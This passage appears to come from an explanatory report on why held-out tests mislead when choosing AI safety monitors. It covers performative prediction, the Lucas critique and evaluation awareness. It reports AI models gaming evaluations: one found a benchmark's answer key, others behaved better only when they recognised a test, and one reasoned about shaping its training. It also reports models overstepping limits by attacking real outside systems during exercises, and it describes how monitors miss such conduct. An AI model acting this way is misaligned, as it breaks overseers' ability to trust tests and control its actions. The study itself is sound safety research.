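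A population may also drift on its own, for example when programmers take up a new language and their harmless requests change from month to month. The developer then has to weigh the noise of a small recent sample against the staleness of older data, as economists do when they choose a training window. The developer can still compare candidate monitors fairly on recent data, because the drift would have happened with any of them.

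Held-out comparisons can fail more badly when the monitor itself changes the population. Attackers reword the requests it catches, so a different monitor would lead them to reword different ones. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025) point out in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* that nobody can sample the new population in advance, because it depends on which classifier the developer picks.

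### Two monitors

Suppose monitor A misses 4% of attacks on held-out data and monitor B misses 8%. If the developer tested each on its own sample of 1,000 attacks, the gap is nearly four standard errors, so A looks like the safe choice. Attackers then look for ways around whichever monitor is in use. They can evade A in 30% of the cases it would have caught, perhaps because it relies on a few phrases, but B in only 2%. The miss rates become

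A: 4% + 0.30 × 96% = 32.8%

B: 8% + 0.02 × 92% = 9.8%

A now misses more than three times as many attacks as B. A larger held-out set would only have made the developer more confident in A.

The choice can reverse even if most attackers never adapt. If a share q of attackers adapts, A misses 4% + 28.8% × q and B misses 8% + 1.84% × q, so B is better once q exceeds about 15%.

### Stable and optimal models

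In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of how data respond to the chosen model. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. For example, if a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, the bank will charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

In their notation, D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the cases it brings about:

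PR(θ) = average of loss(case; θ), with cases drawn from D(θ)

Changing θ changes both the predictions and the cases. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. A model is performatively stable if, on the cases it brings about, no other model has a lower loss, so retraining on those cases would return the same model.

The two monitors show how these can differ. We assume that a rewording that evades one monitor doesn't affect the other. The table gives both monitors' miss rates on the attacks that follow each choice.

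| Monitor in use | Miss rate of A | Miss rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| None (held-out data) | 4% | 8% |
| A | 32.8% | 8% |
| B | 4% | 9.8% |

B is optimal because it misses 9.8% of attacks when in use, while A misses 32.8%. Neither is stable, so a developer who always switches to the monitor that does best on the latest attacks will alternate between them indefinitely. If attackers adapt fully after each switch, the average miss rate is 21.3%, more than twice the rate from keeping B.

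An ordinary held-out comparison uses only one row of the table. Finding the optimal monitor means comparing A's result in the second row with B's in the third, which requires data on the response to each. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) make the same point about models in general in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. A developer can check whether a model is stable using the data that model produces, but showing that it is optimal requires knowing how the population would respond to every alternative.

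Even when a stable model exists, it may not be optimal. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In a version with invented numbers, X is +1 or −1, the forecast probability of heads is 0.5 + θX, and the true probability is 0.5 + 0.2X + 0.2θX. A model fitted before anyone publishes a forecast has θ = 0.2. Publishing that forecast changes the coin's bias, so repeated retraining moves θ to 0.24, then 0.248, and towards 0.25, which is stable. When X = +1, the stable model forecasts a 75% chance of heads, which matches the true chance.

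The optimal value is 0.33. That model forecasts 83% when the true chance is 77%, but the stronger forecast also makes the coin more predictable. The model's average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model and 0.194 for the original one.

### Responding to a published rule

In strategic classification, an institution publishes a decision rule and people then change their features to get a better decision. Each person chooses the new features x′ that maximise

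benefit of x′ under the rule − cost of changing from x to x′

This is called a best response. It doesn't change the true label, since an attacker who rewords a request for malware still wants malware. Perdomo and colleagues treat this setting as a special case of performative prediction in which the best responses determine D(θ).

The simulated loan applicants want a low risk score θ·x, but changing their features reduces their utility by (squared change in features) / 2ε. Their best response is x′ = x − εθ, so they change each feature in proportion to its weight. This lowers their score by ε times the sum of the squared weights.

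By this formula, a model that spreads its weights is harder to game. If two features are nearly identical, a lasso may give one of them a weight of 1, and applicants can lower their score by ε. Ridge regression would give each a weight of about 0.5, which would halve the reduction. This assumes that applicants can change the features separately and with the same effort, which may not hold for the activations that a probe reads.

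A developer who can predict how people will respond to a monitor can allow for it. If a monitor flags scores above 0.5 and every attacker can lower their score by 0.1, a threshold of 0.4 will catch the same attackers as before. It will also flag harmless users who score between 0.4 and 0.5 and have no reason to reword anything. Economists call this problem a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and anticipates the other's reply. Here the developer moves first, and the performatively optimal model is their best move.

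### When repeated retraining settles down

Developers often can't predict the response, so they retrain on the latest data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges to a single stable model if the population responds weakly enough. Their condition uses three quantities:

- ε limits how far the population moves when the parameters change. The distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′.
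- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. A high γ means that the loss rises steeply away from its minimum.

Retraining converges if ε < γ/β. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so if that ratio is 0.5, seven rounds remove more than 99% of the distance. The stable and optimal models are also close together when ε is small relative to γ.

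If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 when the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so the retrained forecast alternates between 0 and 1 and never reaches the best forecast, one half. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) says that the conditions for convergence are limited and that discrete jumps like this one are common in practice. An alarm is also a jump, since a small change in a monitor's parameters can determine whether it blocks an attack and therefore whether the attacker tries something else.

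Shrinkage can help retraining converge, apart from its effect on overfitting. A penalty on squared weights adds curvature to the loss, and Perdomo and colleagues note that this can produce convergence when the original loss has too little curvature. The penalty doesn't make the population respond less to a given change in parameters.

Calibration is also affected when the data respond to the chosen model. Conformal prediction uses held-out errors to set ranges or thresholds with a guaranteed error rate, much like setting a threshold from harmless prompts. According to *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), the same sensitivity parameter determines whether retraining converges and whether such guarantees are possible.

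All of this assumes that the population responds only to the current model. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, allow the response to depend on the past as well. In one of their examples, retraining converges only if ε is below one half, whereas without memory it would converge for any ε below one.

Slow responses can also mislead a developer who checks a monitor soon after deployment. In one version of Brown and colleagues' model, a fixed share of the population adapts to the current classifier in each period. If 10% of the remaining attackers adapt each month, monitor A would miss 6.9% of attacks after one month and monitor B would miss 8.2%, so A still looks better. After two months, A would miss 9.5% and B would miss 8.3%. Brown and colleagues therefore also study a strategy of waiting for the population to settle before retraining. This sometimes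 takes fewer rounds of retraining, but it leaves an outdated model in place for longer.

### The Lucas critique

Economists met this problem long before machine learning. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces related ideas to work on economic forecasting in 1928. The best-known version is Robert Lucas's argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), now called the Lucas critique.

Governments had been using forecasting models to compare policies. Lucas accepted that the models forecast well over short periods, but argued that this was no evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy. The models' parameters summarised the decisions of households and firms, who would decide differently under a different policy.

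His main example was the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In a simplified version of his model,

output above trend = b × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

because sellers partly mistake a general rise in prices for higher demand for their own goods. Suppose b is 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation. A year of 4% inflation then raises output 1% above trend. As long as expectations stay near 2%, an economist will find a stable link between inflation and output that also holds on held-out years. If the government then keeps inflation at 4% permanently, people come to expect it and output returns to trend.

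Lucas distinguished this from drift, in which parameters change for reasons unrelated to policy. Forecasters can handle drift by refitting their models and giving recent data more weight, and he thought this explained much of their success. But refitting doesn't show how people would behave under an untried policy. Choosing a monitor is a policy decision in this sense, because it changes what attackers do.

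Lucas thought economists could predict how people would respond to a policy that followed a clear and publicly understood rule, but not how they would respond to unannounced changes, because those responses would be unsystematic. A developer who keeps a monitor's rule secret may delay evasion but makes it harder to predict, while publishing the rule helps people evade it.

### Stock predictors after publication

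Lucas's argument was mostly theoretical. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured what happened to 97 published predictors of which stocks would outperform others. For each one, they formed a portfolio that bought the fifth of stocks with the best predicted returns and sold short the fifth with the worst. They then compared its returns over three periods:

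| Period | Average monthly return | Change from original sample |
|---|---|---|
| Original study's sample | 0.58% | |
| After the sample, before publication | 0.43% | −26% |
| After publication | 0.25% | −58% |

The last two returns are regression estimates, which compare each predictor with its own earlier performance.

A held-out test would reveal the 26% decline. That decline includes the winner's curse, since researchers tend to publish the predictors that did best in their samples. McLean and Pontiff treat it as an upper limit on statistical bias, because some investors would have read the research before publication. They attribute the further 32 percentage points to investors learning about the predictors and trading on them. An investor who relied on the held-out returns from before publication would have expected 0.43% a month and received about 43% less after publication.

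The decline might have had other causes, such as trading becoming cheaper over time, but it remained when McLean and Pontiff controlled for a general time trend. Trading in the affected stocks also increased after publication. Returns fell less for predictors concentrated in stocks that are costly to trade, as expected if investors were responding to an opportunity. Returns fell more for predictors with higher original returns, but this is weaker evidence because the winner's curse would produce the same pattern.

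Some predictability survived, so the response was only partial. The decline in stock returns was also a side effect of investors trying to make money. An attacker is trying to make the monitor fail, so that decline is a poor guide to how large an attacker's effect might be.

### Investors who learn

The model in *Market efficiency in the age of big data* (Martin and Nagel, 2022) appears more favourable to held-out tests. Investors in the model price stocks by forecasting dividends from many company characteristics. They don't know how much each characteristic matters, so they estimate it from past data with optimal shrinkage.

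The investors' estimates still contain errors, and these errors correlate with the characteristics. An economist who later runs a regression on the full sample will find that the characteristics "predicted" returns, even though no investor could have known this at the time. In simulations with 1,000 stocks, the investors had learned for four periods of roughly a decade each. With more than 500 characteristics, a test that should wrongly detect predictability 5% of the time did so more than 90% of the time.

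Out-of-sample tests avoid this problem. A portfolio based on one period's regression earns zero on average in any other period, because the investors have already used the available information as well as anyone could. Martin and Nagel found a similar contrast in US data when they predicted each stock's return from its previous 120 months of returns. The in-sample regression detected several well-known patterns, but out-of-sample predictability was much weaker and had almost vanished in recent years.

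This adds to the case against Inoue and Kilian's preference for in-sample tests. Their argument about statistical power applies if a fixed process generates returns, but when investors are still learning, in-sample and out-of-sample tests correspond to different hypotheses.

Martin and Nagel's setting does not show that held-out tests are reliable whenever the other side learns, because their investors learn about dividends, not about the economist's test. Dividends follow the same process whatever the economist does, and test-period returns would be the same whichever forecasting model the economist had chosen. Martin and Nagel describe the setting as "without strategic interactions".

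An attacker learns about the monitor, so the attacks after deployment depend on which monitor the developer chose. The held-out attacks are still out of sample in the statistical sense, but the choice then changes the population they came from. Optimal learning offers no protection here, because investors who learn optimally in the model remove predictable returns, and an attacker who learned equally well would remove the patterns that the monitor depends on.

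### Learning from data collected before deployment

In recent theoretical work, Kirev and colleagues show that a developer who knows what form the response will take can allow for it without deploying anything. In their main case, each prediction changes the probability of the predicted outcome according to a known linear formula. Using this formula to correct the ordinary held-out error gives an unbiased estimate of the error after deployment. Any class of classifiers that is learnable when the data don't respond to the model is then also learnable in this case.

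The two-monitor calculation works in a similar way. A developer who knew both evasion rates could calculate the final miss rates from the held-out data. If the developer knows only that attackers will evade A in between 2% and 30% of cases, A's final miss rate could be anywhere from 5.9% to 32.8%, and more held-out attacks won't narrow that range.

Kirev and colleagues prove that this limit is unavoidable in their linear setting. If the unknown parameters of the response lie in ranges with a total width of ε, every learning method has some case in which, with probability at least one half, its error is at least ε/4 above the best achievable. This holds for any amount of data.

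They also cover more general responses, but only if no case becomes more common by more than a fixed factor. This condition rules out cases that could not have occurred in the original data, so an attacker who invents a new kind of prompt violates it, however large the original collection was.

In strategic classification, people can change their features in response to the classifier, which may make learning harder. Theorists measure the complexity of a class of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. A class can be learned from a finite amount of data only if this number is finite. In 2025, *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* reported that strategic responses generally leave the complexity unchanged or increase it. The paper found no class in which it rose from finite to infinite and suggested that there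 may be none.

*Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) constructs such a class of classifiers. A small version has four classifiers on the number line. The first approves no points, the second approves only 1.1, the third only 2.01, and the fourth only 1.11 and 2.11. No two classifiers approve the same point, so no pair of points can receive all four combinations of labels, and the VC dimension is 1.

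Now suppose everyone can move by up to a third to reach an approved point. For people who start at 1⅓ and 2⅓, the four classifiers approve neither, only the first, only the second, and both, so the VC dimension rises to 2. Filmus and colleagues extend the construction to any number of points, and then to a single class whose VC dimension becomes infinite.

That class is highly artificial. They also prove that learning remains possible if arithmetic, exponentials, logarithms and comparisons are enough to describe both the classifiers and the permitted changes. This covers neural networks with common activation functions and many standard measures of distance. The result is reassuring about probes in principle, but the amount of data required grows with the number of parameters, and the most general version gives no explicit figure. The result also requires a description of what people can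 change, and a developer would struggle to describe every rewording that preserves an attacker's purpose.

### Choosing by worst regret

If the developer can't say how attackers will respond, they can at least list the possibilities. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, argue that researchers should replace ordinary held-out validation with an evaluation across all the populations they consider possible. They favour choosing by maximum regret:

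regret of a candidate in a population = its expected loss − the lowest loss achievable in that population

The analyst finds each candidate's maximum regret across the populations, then picks the candidate with the lowest maximum. The expected loss averages over all the training samples the analyst might have drawn, so the method also accounts for chance variation in the fitted models.

The next table applies a simplified version to the two monitors, assuming that both are already fitted and are the only options. The last row adds a more pessimistic scenario in which attackers learn to evade B in 60% of the cases it would otherwise have caught.

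| Response | A misses | B misses | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 4.0% | 8.0% | 0 | 4.0 |
| Evasion of 30% for A, 2% for B | 32.8% | 9.8% | 23.0 | 0 |
| Evasion of 30% for A, 60% for B | 32.8% | 63.2% | 0 | 30.4 |

With only the first two rows, B's maximum regret is 4 points and A's is 23, so the developer would choose B. Adding the third row raises B's maximum to 30.4, which changes the choice to A. The developer would also choose A if every possibility on the list had at most 10% of attackers adapting. The method requires the developer to state these assumptions, but it can't determine which possibilities belong on the list.

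Maximum regret also doesn't account for how likely each population is. A developer who thinks the third row is very unlikely might prefer to weight the rows by probability and minimise the average miss rate. Dominitz and Manski accept that this is reasonable when the probabilities have a credible basis. There is often no such basis for attacks that nobody has yet tried.

The full method takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 possible populations and 1,000 simulated training samples from each, the analyst has to fit every candidate a million times, which is feasible for a small regression but not for a fine-tuned language model. Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that their approach isn't yet tractable for problems with many variables, such as predicting heart attacks from more than 16,000 patient characteristics. For monitors that are already fitted, the calculation is as simple as the one in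 the table, and the hard part is filling in the miss rates.

Their claim that ordinary held-out evaluation "cannot yield generalizable lessons" goes further than the evidence supports. For a finished monitor and a population that stays the same, Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid guarantee from a single held-out sample. Their objection is much stronger when the population may change, because a held-out score contains no information about populations missing from the data.

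Their approach also needs adjusting for opponents who respond to the choice of monitor. In their medical example, a doctor chooses between monitoring a patient and treating them aggressively, and the choice doesn't affect whether the patient has the disease. For a monitor, each row must specify how attackers would respond to each candidate, as the table does. The held-out data supply only the first row, so the developer has to get the others from attackers who have had a chance to work against each monitor.

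## Tests with attackers and AI systems that adapt

Users revise requests that a monitor blocks, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and training can reward a model for scoring well on the monitor. These adaptations break different assumptions behind held-out testing, so a remedy for one may not work for another.

### Users who try again

When users can revise blocked requests, the requests a monitor receives depend on which monitor the developer chose. Its performative risk, meaning its expected loss on the requests it receives once deployed, therefore differs from its held-out loss. In general, a monitor that does well on a fixed set of recorded attacks does worse against attackers who can see the outcome and try again. Recording more attacks of the same kind doesn't reveal the monitor's miss rate against these attackers.

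Recall is also measured per request, but the harm may depend on whether one determined person succeeds at least once. If a monitor misses 5% of harmful requests and someone makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. One person's attempts tend to be similar, which lowers this chance, but anything the person learns from a refusal raises it. Tests that replay attacks, like the test of the Iris Cyber Probe, can't measure how much people learn from refusals.

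Misuse in real traffic is a better source of test cases. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and describes how misuse had changed since the company's 2025 reports. Anthropic used what it learned from these cases to strengthen its safeguards. But such a collection contains only detected misuse, so a monitor's recall on it will probably be higher than its recall on all misuse, especially if the same monitor helped to find the cases.

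### Models that recognise a test

Held-out testing assumes that an AI system will handle a task in ordinary use as it did in the test. Even if users never adapt, this assumption can fail if the system has evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested, because it may then act differently in the test.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) define the size of the problem in *The Evaluation Differential*:

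evaluation differential = P_T − P_D

P_T is the rate of some behaviour when a task appears in a test-like context, and P_D is the rate when the same task appears in a context that resembles ordinary use. In an invented example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer considers anything up to 10% acceptable. If the differential, P_T − P_D, is −20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25%.

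An average over both contexts can't measure the differential. Suppose one model behaves well in every test and never in ordinary use, while another behaves well half the time in both. On an equal mix of the two contexts, both models score 50%, but the differential is 100 percentage points for the first and zero for the second. Running more tests doesn't help either, because tests estimate only P_T.

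Models can often tell tests from real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 was answering questions from BrowseComp, a web research benchmark. The model inferred from the form of the questions that they came from a benchmark, guessed which one, found the answer key and used it. Anthropic has also used a tool that turns activations into written descriptions to look for signs that a model recognised a test. These signs appeared in about 26% of problems from one coding benchmark and 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations.

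Probes give similar evidence. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct could separate test prompts from deployment prompts, and that the probes also classified current safety tests correctly. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built probes for six open-weight models from 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They tested the probes on 100 messages from real users and 100 prompts from an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, every model's probe had an AUROC above 0.7. This figure somewhat overstates the probes' performance, because it comes from the best of many layers and the two groups of prompts also differ in style.

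The same models rarely mentioned being tested. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers from each model and found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The correlation between a prompt's probe score and the awareness stated in the answer never exceeded 0.19, so a developer can't use one measure in place of the other.

### Raising and lowering awareness

To find out whether recognition changes behaviour, researchers have to change the recognition and keep the task the same. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, did this in 2025. They had trained models including o3 and o4-mini to avoid scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals that nobody intended. The rate fell from around 13% to 0.4%, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure…*

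The training also made the models more aware of their situation, which might explain part of the improvement. To test this, the researchers edited the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being tested and decreased when they inserted it. The 0.4% therefore probably understates how often the trained models would scheme if they saw no sign of a test.

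In a follow-up published in March 2026, OpenAI traced o3's awareness of being tested to an earlier training stage aimed only at improving capabilities. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model's output mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. Yet in many of the tests, the rate of misaligned actions stayed high or increased. More awareness doesn't always mean better behaviour, because a model that recognises a test may still misjudge what the test rewards.

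Another approach is steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it writes. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Apollo's chief executive, describes how Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more. In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, Abdelnabi and Salem steered several reasoning models towards and away from test awareness. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) note in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that the effects on safety differed in size and direction between models. Strong steering can damage a model's general performance. Heidari and colleagues found that it sometimes produced empty answers, so a change in behaviour after steering isn't always due to a change in test awareness.

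The simplest intervention is to tell the model that it is being evaluated. *Value Leakage* (2026) measures how far models' own values bias their answers. In one of its tests, a note about evaluation made almost all the models mention testing more often and show less bias. Claude Opus 4.7's bias fell almost to zero, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's reversed direction. However, a model that is told about a test may respond differently from one that infers it is being tested, because the model may also take the note as a sign that the evaluator expects careful answers.

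Other studies found much smaller effects. Donnelly and colleagues report that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models from inserting or removing statements of awareness. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) compared continuations of a model's reasoning with and without a sentence about being tested. Keeping a sentence about a safety test raised refusals by 3.9 percentage points, while keeping one about a capability test raised them by 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

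Those small effects don't contradict the work by OpenAI and Apollo. The studies used different models, and covert actions in a long task may be more sensitive to awareness than the answer to a single question. Cutting a sentence about a safety test also doesn't remove the model's recognition that it is being tested. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, the models mentioned being tested again in 69% of the continuations from which the researchers had cut such a sentence. According to the paper, these continuations may differ from the rest in other ways, so even the 3.9 points may not be a causal effect. A developer can't assume that the effect is large or small for a new model without testing it.

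### Awareness that a model doesn't state

Developers usually measure test awareness by having a language model search the chain of thought for statements about being tested. This can give the wrong trend between models. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison of two Claude models by the UK government's AI Security Institute. When the institute asked the models after each interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests and Opus 4.5 identified 12.5%. But without being asked, Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

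A model's awareness that it is being tested can affect its behaviour even when it doesn't state that awareness. Montoya, Haskins and Adams show this in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They studied models trained to write type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in tests than in deployment. They resampled one model's reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test, and the model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65.3 points.

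Knowledge about tests may also influence a model even when it doesn't say it is being tested. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Deckenbach and co-authors that models scored as safer if training had taught them how evaluations are designed, even when they never mentioned a test. Publishing a test's design could therefore affect future models' scores, even if none of its questions are revealed.

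Probes might detect unstated awareness, but researchers need to know when a model has recognised a test in order to check them. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to supply that information:

1. They fine-tuned it on about 164,000 invented documents describing models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested.
2. They trained it to stop mentioning tests or the symbol in its reasoning, while still adding the symbol.
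3. They used the symbol as a label and tried to predict it from the activations that came before it.

How often the symbol appeared depended strongly on what the researchers told the model. On HarmBench requests, it appeared in 5% of answers without instructions about evaluation and 94% when the instructions mentioned one. When the instructions ruled out an evaluation, it appeared in less than 1% of answers on every dataset. Without either instruction, it appeared mainly in answers to questions with exam-like formats, such as multiple choice, so it measures only part of what a model might detect.

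None of the detection methods was reliable. The best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four datasets, and the best versions of two other methods reached 0.717 and 0.632. These figures overstate performance because each is the best of several attempts on the same data. On one dataset, the first word of the prompt alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973, so a high score there is weak evidence. The results come from a single trained model, but they show that a probe can separate test prompts from user messages without detecting when the model recognises a test.

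### Monitors validated on test transcripts

Evaluation awareness affects monitors because developers often get their examples of misbehaviour from tests. Suppose an AI system misbehaves in 50 of 10,000 test transcripts and the monitor catches 45 of them, a recall of 90%. In 10,000 deployment transcripts, the system misbehaves in the same way 50 times, but also takes a different kind of harmful action 200 times because it detects no sign of a test. If the monitor again catches 45 of the 50 but only 40 of the 200, its recall is 34%.

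Ten times as many test transcripts would narrow the 95% confidence interval around the measured recall of 90% from 79–96% to 87–92%, but the true recall in deployment would still be far outside it. Missed cases rise from 5 to 165 because recall falls and the AI system also misbehaves more often.

Probes have a further weakness because activations contain information about whether a prompt looks like a test. If a developer takes harmful examples from tests and harmless ones from real traffic, a probe may learn another dataset shortcut and recognise tests instead of harm.

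### Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

A model can also mistake real surroundings for a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration error had left it available. Because the exercises involved attacking systems, a model that believed everything was simulated was more likely to take harmful actions.

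In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. To check whether it could have recognized that they were real, Anthropic showed the output of each of its actions to separate copies of the model, without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be evidence of a real system, while the model had clearly done so for only about 1% of its actions during the incident.

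Anthropic then reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped the original upload plan in every run, though the model still looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of those runs.

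A second model, used internally for research, also discounted evidence, though less severely. While deciding whether the internet was real, it treated 31% of its observations as signs of a real system, compared with 66% when a separate copy judged them individually. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise authorised the attack. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice prohibiting access reduced the share of runs in which it engaged the target from about 69% to 23%, and an instruction from the user reduced it to zero. Tests that vary only how realistic the surroundings look would miss this failure.

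Anthropic at first concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It now says it shouldn't have relied so heavily on the models' statements. Its tools for reading activations weakly suggest that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express, but Anthropic considers that evidence inconclusive.

Tests before release had not revealed the problem. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that could not be solved within its permitted scope and that gave mixed signs of being real or simulated. Its tests also did not clearly distinguish two versions of Mythos 5, one trained on tasks that reward a model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle and one trained without them. The version trained without them scored slightly worse on alignment, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs and employees found that version more usable, so Anthropic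 released it. It now regards leaving out those tasks as a mistake.

The incidents also provided an unplanned test of Anthropic's monitors. The table shows roughly what share of each model's actions these monitors would have flagged. The cyber classifiers look for misuse by users, auto mode checks each action a coding agent proposes, and the offline monitor is a prompted language model that reads transcripts afterwards.

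| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto mode | 66% | 7% | 55% |
| Offline monitor | 1% | Some | 50% |
| Offline monitor, without the model's reasoning | 50% | None | Not reported |

The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Hiding that reasoning from the monitor fixed this for Mythos 5 but not for the internal model, whose actions looked harmless until the model wrote about the harm. A developer who used either incident alone to decide what the monitor should read would have made the wrong choice for the other. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught all three incidents, though probably with more false alarms.

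### Training on the monitor's score

If a developer uses a monitor's score as a reward in training, the monitor's errors help determine what the AI system learns. This violates the assumption that the system's outputs don't depend on the monitor. OpenAI warns that training against a model's chain of thought or against probes may make the model better at avoiding detection.

An example shows why the old recall no longer applies. Suppose a system produces 100 harmful outputs and the monitor flags 90. Training that removed exactly those 90 would leave ten that the monitor misses, so its recall would be zero. The system would be safer, but the monitor would no longer provide any protection. Recall on more held-out data from before the training would still be 90%. To measure the new recall, the developer would need new outputs from the trained system, labelled by something other than the monitor.

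The same pressure can arise when nobody trains on the monitor directly. OpenAI points out that developers turn misbehaviour they catch in deployment into new tests, then improve the model until it passes them. These tests leave out any misbehaviour that nobody catches.

OpenAI also found that capability training made o3 reason more about how its tasks might be graded or monitored, which OpenAI calls metagaming. Later training had mixed effects. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the intended reasons or stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. In a test of deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

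Some models also reason about the effects of training. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research noticed in transcripts from standard tests that the model occasionally considered how its actions would shape future models, although the tests mentioned neither training nor future models. For instance, it sometimes reasoned that training might reinforce a misaligned action and make similar ones more likely, and it took this into account when deciding what to do.

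In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. A misaligned model could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep its goals unchanged and pursue them after deployment. Such a model would also pass any held-out test it mistook for training. The report doesn't show that GLM-5.3 has hidden goals. Højmark and Newman's best guess, from reading many transcripts, is that the reasoning developed from metagaming and reward-seeking during training.

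### Evidence for the remedies

The best-supported remedy for reusing a test set is to collect new cases after freezing the monitor. This removes the winner's curse, and if the cases come from people who have already encountered the monitor, it also measures how they have responded to it so far. The incidents were a fresh test for the cyber classifiers and auto mode, which Anthropic had not built for such failures. But there were only three incidents, and a monitor that catches three out of three independent cases could still have a true recall as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. Anthropic's newer blocking monitors reliably catch the same behaviour, but that is weaker evidence because Anthropic designed them to detect attempts to escape a test environment.

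Private test sets stop developers from tuning on the test and keep its answers out of training data. They do less to prevent evaluation awareness, because a private test can still look like a test. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised BrowseComp from the form of its questions, and a model that knows how evaluations are designed could recognise a test it has never seen. Private test sets also lose their value with repeated use, as other test sets do.

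Making tests resemble deployment is a more direct way to address models' awareness of being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that this awareness depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. Removing instructions for the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models. It isn't clear that this would also remove awareness that a model doesn't state.

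Vishwarupe and colleagues propose running the same tasks in test-like and deployment-like contexts, scoring both by the same rule and reporting the difference. This would expose a model that behaves well only in tests, if the deployment-like version is convincing. Some tasks, such as competitive benchmarks, have no natural counterpart in ordinary use. The researchers have applied their framework only to past incidents, so there is little evidence yet that it would change a decision in advance.

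Anthropic had the same problem when it recreated its incidents in simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every such run, the model had correctly described at least part of its surroundings as fake. The newer models seem to be an improvement, but these results can't show how any of them would act if they believed everything was real.

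Real traffic doesn't need to be made realistic, but misbehaviour in it may be so rare that a random sample contains few cases. Automated review allows larger searches. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own tests and training, and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found the four incidents already identified and no others of similar severity. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed one of the four, so automated searches can also miss cases.

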